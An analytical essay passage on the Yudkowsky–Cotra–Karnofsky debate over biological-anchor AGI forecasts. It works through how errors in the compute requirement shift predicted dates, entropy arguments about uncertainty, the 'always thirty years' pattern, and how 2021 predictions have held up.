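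Yudkowsky thinks biology can't supply those limits, because AGI will come by a route that uses computation differently from the one being modelled. Cotra models about ten trillion rounds of gradient descent on a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters. He is sure that nobody will do this, since researchers look for the cheapest and earliest way to reach a goal. Her model does allow for better algorithms, but he objects that they only reduce the computation that route needs, whereas he expects researchers to abandon the route. The first AGI might have a major component that isn't a neural network at all, in which case an estimate of neural network parameters wouldn't apply to that component.

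### How far an error moves the date

The third step is partly a claim about arithmetic. In the formula for the wait, an error in R shifts the result less when effective compute grows faster. The table gives the shift in years at three growth rates: 10.7-fold, from Epoch AI's data since 2020; 3.6-fold, which Scott Alexander attributes to the older models; and 2.24-fold, from the earlier example in which spending on chips only keeps pace with the economy.

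| Error in R | At 10.7× a year | At 3.6× a year | At 2.24× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.9 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Millionfold | 5.8 | 10.8 | 17 |
| 10^17-fold (one lifetime to all of evolution) | 16.5 | 31 | 49 |

So the third step is false as a general rule. If growth stays as fast as it has been, a forecaster can be wrong about R by a factor of a thousand and still get the date right to within three years. Even confusing a single lifetime's computation with that of all evolution would shift the date by less than two decades.

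The history of these forecasts partly supports Yudkowsky, though. By the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, about nine of Cotra's ten years of error came from algorithmic progress, part of one of the two factors Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. That error is large, but much smaller than we would expect from a forecaster with no idea when AGI becomes feasible.

The calculation is less reassuring if R is infinite, meaning that no known method would produce AGI at any scale. Suppose a forecaster thinks R is equally likely to be anywhere in the 12 orders of magnitude above the largest runs so far. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the longest possible wait is 11.7 years and the median is 5.8. If the forecaster also gives a 30% chance that R is infinite and that nobody will find the missing method within those 11.7 years, the median rises to 8.3 years. At 50% it reaches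 11.7. Above 50%, the median depends on when somebody discovers the missing method rather than on the trend in effective compute.

Doubt about whether today's methods can work at all shifts the median much more than it lowers the chance of AGI in the next few years. In the same example, the chance of AGI within five years is 43% if R is certainly finite, 30% if R has a 30% chance of being infinite, and 21% if that chance is 50%.

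The arithmetic is also not very reassuring if knowledge advances in jumps. The reconstruction of progress up to 2023 estimates that replacing the LSTM with the transformer was worth about a 350-fold increase in compute at that year's scale. Another discovery of that size would bring the date forward by about two and a half years at 10.7-fold growth a year, and most forecasts could tolerate an error that large. Yudkowsky credits gradient descent with ten orders of magnitude. A second discovery like that would cover ten of the twelve orders in the example, so AGI would most likely become feasible as soon as the discovery was made, whatever the hardware trend.

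### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made. Her report estimates when developers could afford one very expensive route to transformative AI, but doesn't predict that they will take it. By the time they can afford it, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. The estimate can therefore serve as a rough latest date for transformative AI, even if nobody knows whether a cheaper route exists.

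If the model's date is read as an upper bound, Yudkowsky's point about the unknown route is not an objection, because an upper bound allows for AGI arriving sooner if researchers find a route that needs less computing power. Cotra had already made the same point about such routes, and she and Karnofsky treated the model's result as one input to a judgement. Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was then about 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and expected it within 15 years.

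The bound is only useful if methods close to those of 2021 could eventually produce AGI with enough computing power. Yudkowsky thought they probably couldn't, because he expected the GPT design to level off when scaled up. Karnofsky thought that something not far from that design would be a strong contender, given a huge amount of computing power and decades of further work. He called this assumption "tentative and probably true", where Yudkowsky had called it tentative and probably false. The two essays therefore disagree mainly about whether R, the computing requirement, is finite with such methods. The arithmetic is also weakest on this question.

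Karnofsky also answered the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI kept improving as its useful power consumption rose, reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption, and was learning to see and recognise speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation did behave roughly like this. It's a good reply because it turns a question of principle into one that people can check. But it doesn't give a precise requirement, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude.

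In the discussion of his reply, a commenter who builds tests for language models pointed out that the bound also takes suitable data for granted. A transformer can't learn from ordinary life as an infant's brain can, so developers need the right data as well as computing power. Nobody knew, for example, whether existing text contained enough to teach a model physics. Karnofsky considered this a stronger objection than Yudkowsky's, but answered that money and effort would move to data once computing power was plentiful, and that several decades is a long time. Models have since become good at graduate-level science questions, which resolves the physics example, but a lack of data could still limit them in skills that people rarely write down.

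### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky concedes a problem in his own dialogue, where his imagined Open Philanthropy points out a conflict between his claims that the 2050 forecast isn't even a soft upper bound and that it is predictably too late. If the modelled route would work, the forecast is a soft upper bound, and routes that need less computing power make it an overestimate. If the route wouldn't work, the world's ignorance may raise the requirement by more than the model allows, and the model's flaws don't show that its date is too late.

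He admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He now says that the biological estimate tells us very little about when AGI will arrive, and that he thinks, from his own understanding of AI, that dates centred on 2050 are too late. Someone who accepts only the essay's attack on the model should discard the 2050 forecast without replacing it, though readers could easily take the attack as an argument for earlier dates.

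### Is a vague forecast any use?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo argued that the objection was a reason to change the model's inputs but keep its structure. He ignores Cotra's six anchors and enters his own probabilities for R. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that estimating R is the hard part, so a model that leaves it to the user leaves out most of the work. That's true, but the model can still calculate the dates that a belief about R implies, which most people can't do in their heads.

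Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who defended Yudkowsky's argument in the same thread, went further and thought that anyone who knew how to turn computing power into AGI would know how to build it, so AGI would already be near. This goes too far, because people can know that a method would work with an enormous amount of computing power without having that much or knowing a method that needs less. Yudkowsky's researchers of 1960 are in this position, since they could rerun evolution if they had an unlimited computer.

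Kokotajlo also thought a distribution over dates was useful for practical decisions, such as whether to go to graduate school or which research project to start. A six-year degree is a much worse idea if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before it ends than if the chance is 5%. In the example with 12 orders of magnitude, the chance within six years is 51%, or 26% if R has an even chance of being infinite. Either figure is high enough to affect the decision, while whether the median is 2050 or 2070 makes almost no difference to it.

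Yudkowsky accepts part of this. Anyone who makes plans acts as if some dates are more likely than others, and he admits that his own behaviour implies a median arrival date well before 2050. But he doesn't expect such probabilities to be good, and recommends a general policy that would work with two years of warning or less. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for a forecast, because how much time and money to spend on staying ready depends on how likely AGI is to arrive soon.

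A commenter on Karnofsky's reply added that the burden of proof can fall on different people in forecasting and in planning. Someone who predicts AGI within a few years should have to supply evidence, but so should someone who proposes to do nothing about it. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though 10 to 15 years remained, partly because his work would matter most in that case.

### Should more doubt mean a later date?

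Yudkowsky's dialogue includes an invented critic, Humbali, who thinks that admitting uncertainty should move anyone's median later. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each year before then than someone with a wider forecast, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali says that, to the extent that they might be wrong, they should move towards higher entropy and therefore later dates.

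Yudkowsky answers that the argument proves too much. A forecast with a median 50,000 years from now has far higher entropy than either forecast, but it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali himself has to call overconfident.

The argument also fails over much shorter periods. If one forecaster spreads their probability evenly over the 20 years from 2041 to 2060, the entropy is log2 20, or 4.3 bits, and the median is about 2050. If another spreads it evenly over the 30 years from 2026 to 2055, the entropy is 4.9 bits and the median is about 2040. The second forecaster is less certain but expects AGI ten years sooner. One of Yudkowsky's commenters described making the same change to Cotra's forecast, by moving probability from its peak around 2050 to the years just ahead.

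Maximum entropy doesn't give a single forecast, because the result depends on the scale used to measure the wait. Spreading probability evenly over waits of 1 to 100 years gives a median of about 50 years, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the wait gives a median of 10. Other commenters noted that someone who discovers a mistake in their reasoning should return to the forecast they held before making it, which may put AGI earlier or later. If they only think in general that they might be wrong, the width of their forecast already allows for that.

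Humbali's conclusion can still be right in particular cases, for reasons he doesn't give. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the gap is three orders of magnitude, with errors that follow a bell curve. The part of the curve below zero covers the cases where computing power is already sufficient. If a sufficient run would have produced AGI, the absence of AGI rules those cases out. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, this hardly matters, and at 10.7-fold annual growth the median wait is 2.9 years. With a standard deviation of three it rises to 3.5 years, and with six it rises to 5.2. The median moves later because AGI hasn't arrived, and that evidence shifts a vague forecast more than a precise one.

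Yudkowsky also moves his expectations somewhat later, because events have tended to happen more slowly than he guessed. Unlike the mere possibility of error, this pattern is a reason to move a forecast later rather than earlier.

### Do forecasts always say thirty years?

Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. He cites a law, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years away. If so, the number comes from what sounds reasonable to forecasters, and a model with enough adjustable inputs will end up producing it.

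The written source supports less than the law claims. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, then added in brackets that, according to Platt, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Platt's remark, which a later edition describes as a private communication, was about how long people had been making the claim. Vinge then gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

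AI Impacts has collected past forecasts, and Matthew Barnett plotted them in the comments against a line thirty years ahead. He thought the chart more or less confirmed the law that forecasts put AGI about thirty years away, given that the law was half a joke. Another commenter thought forecasts since 1994 were typically about 35 years ahead, with little usable data before that. Karnofsky doubted that a line fitted to the same chart would be close to thirty years. Barnett then fitted one and agreed that it didn't look great for the law. When he removed all forecasts for dates after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the median was 25 years.

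Forecasts of AGI have often clustered around a few decades away, but that is only a typical value, and the forecasts that come up in this debate vary a good deal.

| Forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 1988 | 10 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2029 | 29 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
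| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Metaculus, 2026 (first general AI system) | 2032 | 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

These few well-known examples are not a proper sample. But a forecaster who followed the law would postpone the date by a year every year, and Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for 25 years. The clustering also seems to have moved. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) places the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, mostly well under thirty years away.

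Karnofsky added that "a few decades" may have been a good answer. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he then expected, or earlier, people who gave that answer in the 1990s and 2000s were not far wrong. This defence is limited, because someone who says "thirty years" every year will be right exactly once. Even if forecasts followed the law perfectly, that would show only that forecasters had learned little from their models. Critics would still need another argument to show that AGI was nearer or further away.

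### The expectations of 2021

Both sides also made testable claims. Yudkowsky guessed that the GPT design, even at the size of Cotra's brain-like network, would behave like GPT-4 but not much better. That remains untested at that size, but it was a badly wrong guide to what language models would soon do, since METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 270 times as long as for GPT-4.

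However, unchanged methods would probably not have got nearly so far. The time horizon grew 61-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured a slope at which, with methods held fixed, a hundred times the training compute would lengthen the horizon only about eightfold, and the increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was probably much less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better methods. Yudkowsky was partly right to expect that the 2021 design would need improvement, but the measurements show slow progress with scale and no sign of a ceiling just above GPT-4.

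He was more plainly wrong about mixture-of-experts. He didn't expect it to lead anywhere, and said he would not have drawn attention to it if he had. It has since become a standard way to save computing power. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

He had used mixture-of-experts to illustrate a broader prediction that some new technique within deep learning would upset estimates based on steady progress, and he thought the technique would more likely be something else. Training models to reason at length fits that description well. He was also right that Cotra's halving time of two to three years was too long.

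On Open Philanthropy's side, Karnofsky thought it a mistake to be confident that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040. Almost five years later, the leading systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the evidence favours him so far, with 14 years to go. His date looks worse, since most current forecasts are closer to Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" than to 2060, although nobody can score either until AGI arrives. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast similarly concludes that most of the assumptions people challenged in Cotra's report held up, but that its headline date no longer seems plausible.

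Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who offers a median date should be tested on whether their model also makes bold predictions about the next few years. The Open Philanthropy he imagines objects that a model with a wide distribution shouldn't have to. But the older models did make one such prediction, about the growth of effective compute, and by Alexander's figures, effective compute after five years was more than 200 times higher than they implied. Yudkowsky is harder to test, because he considers naming years harmful and had deliberately avoided working out his own median.
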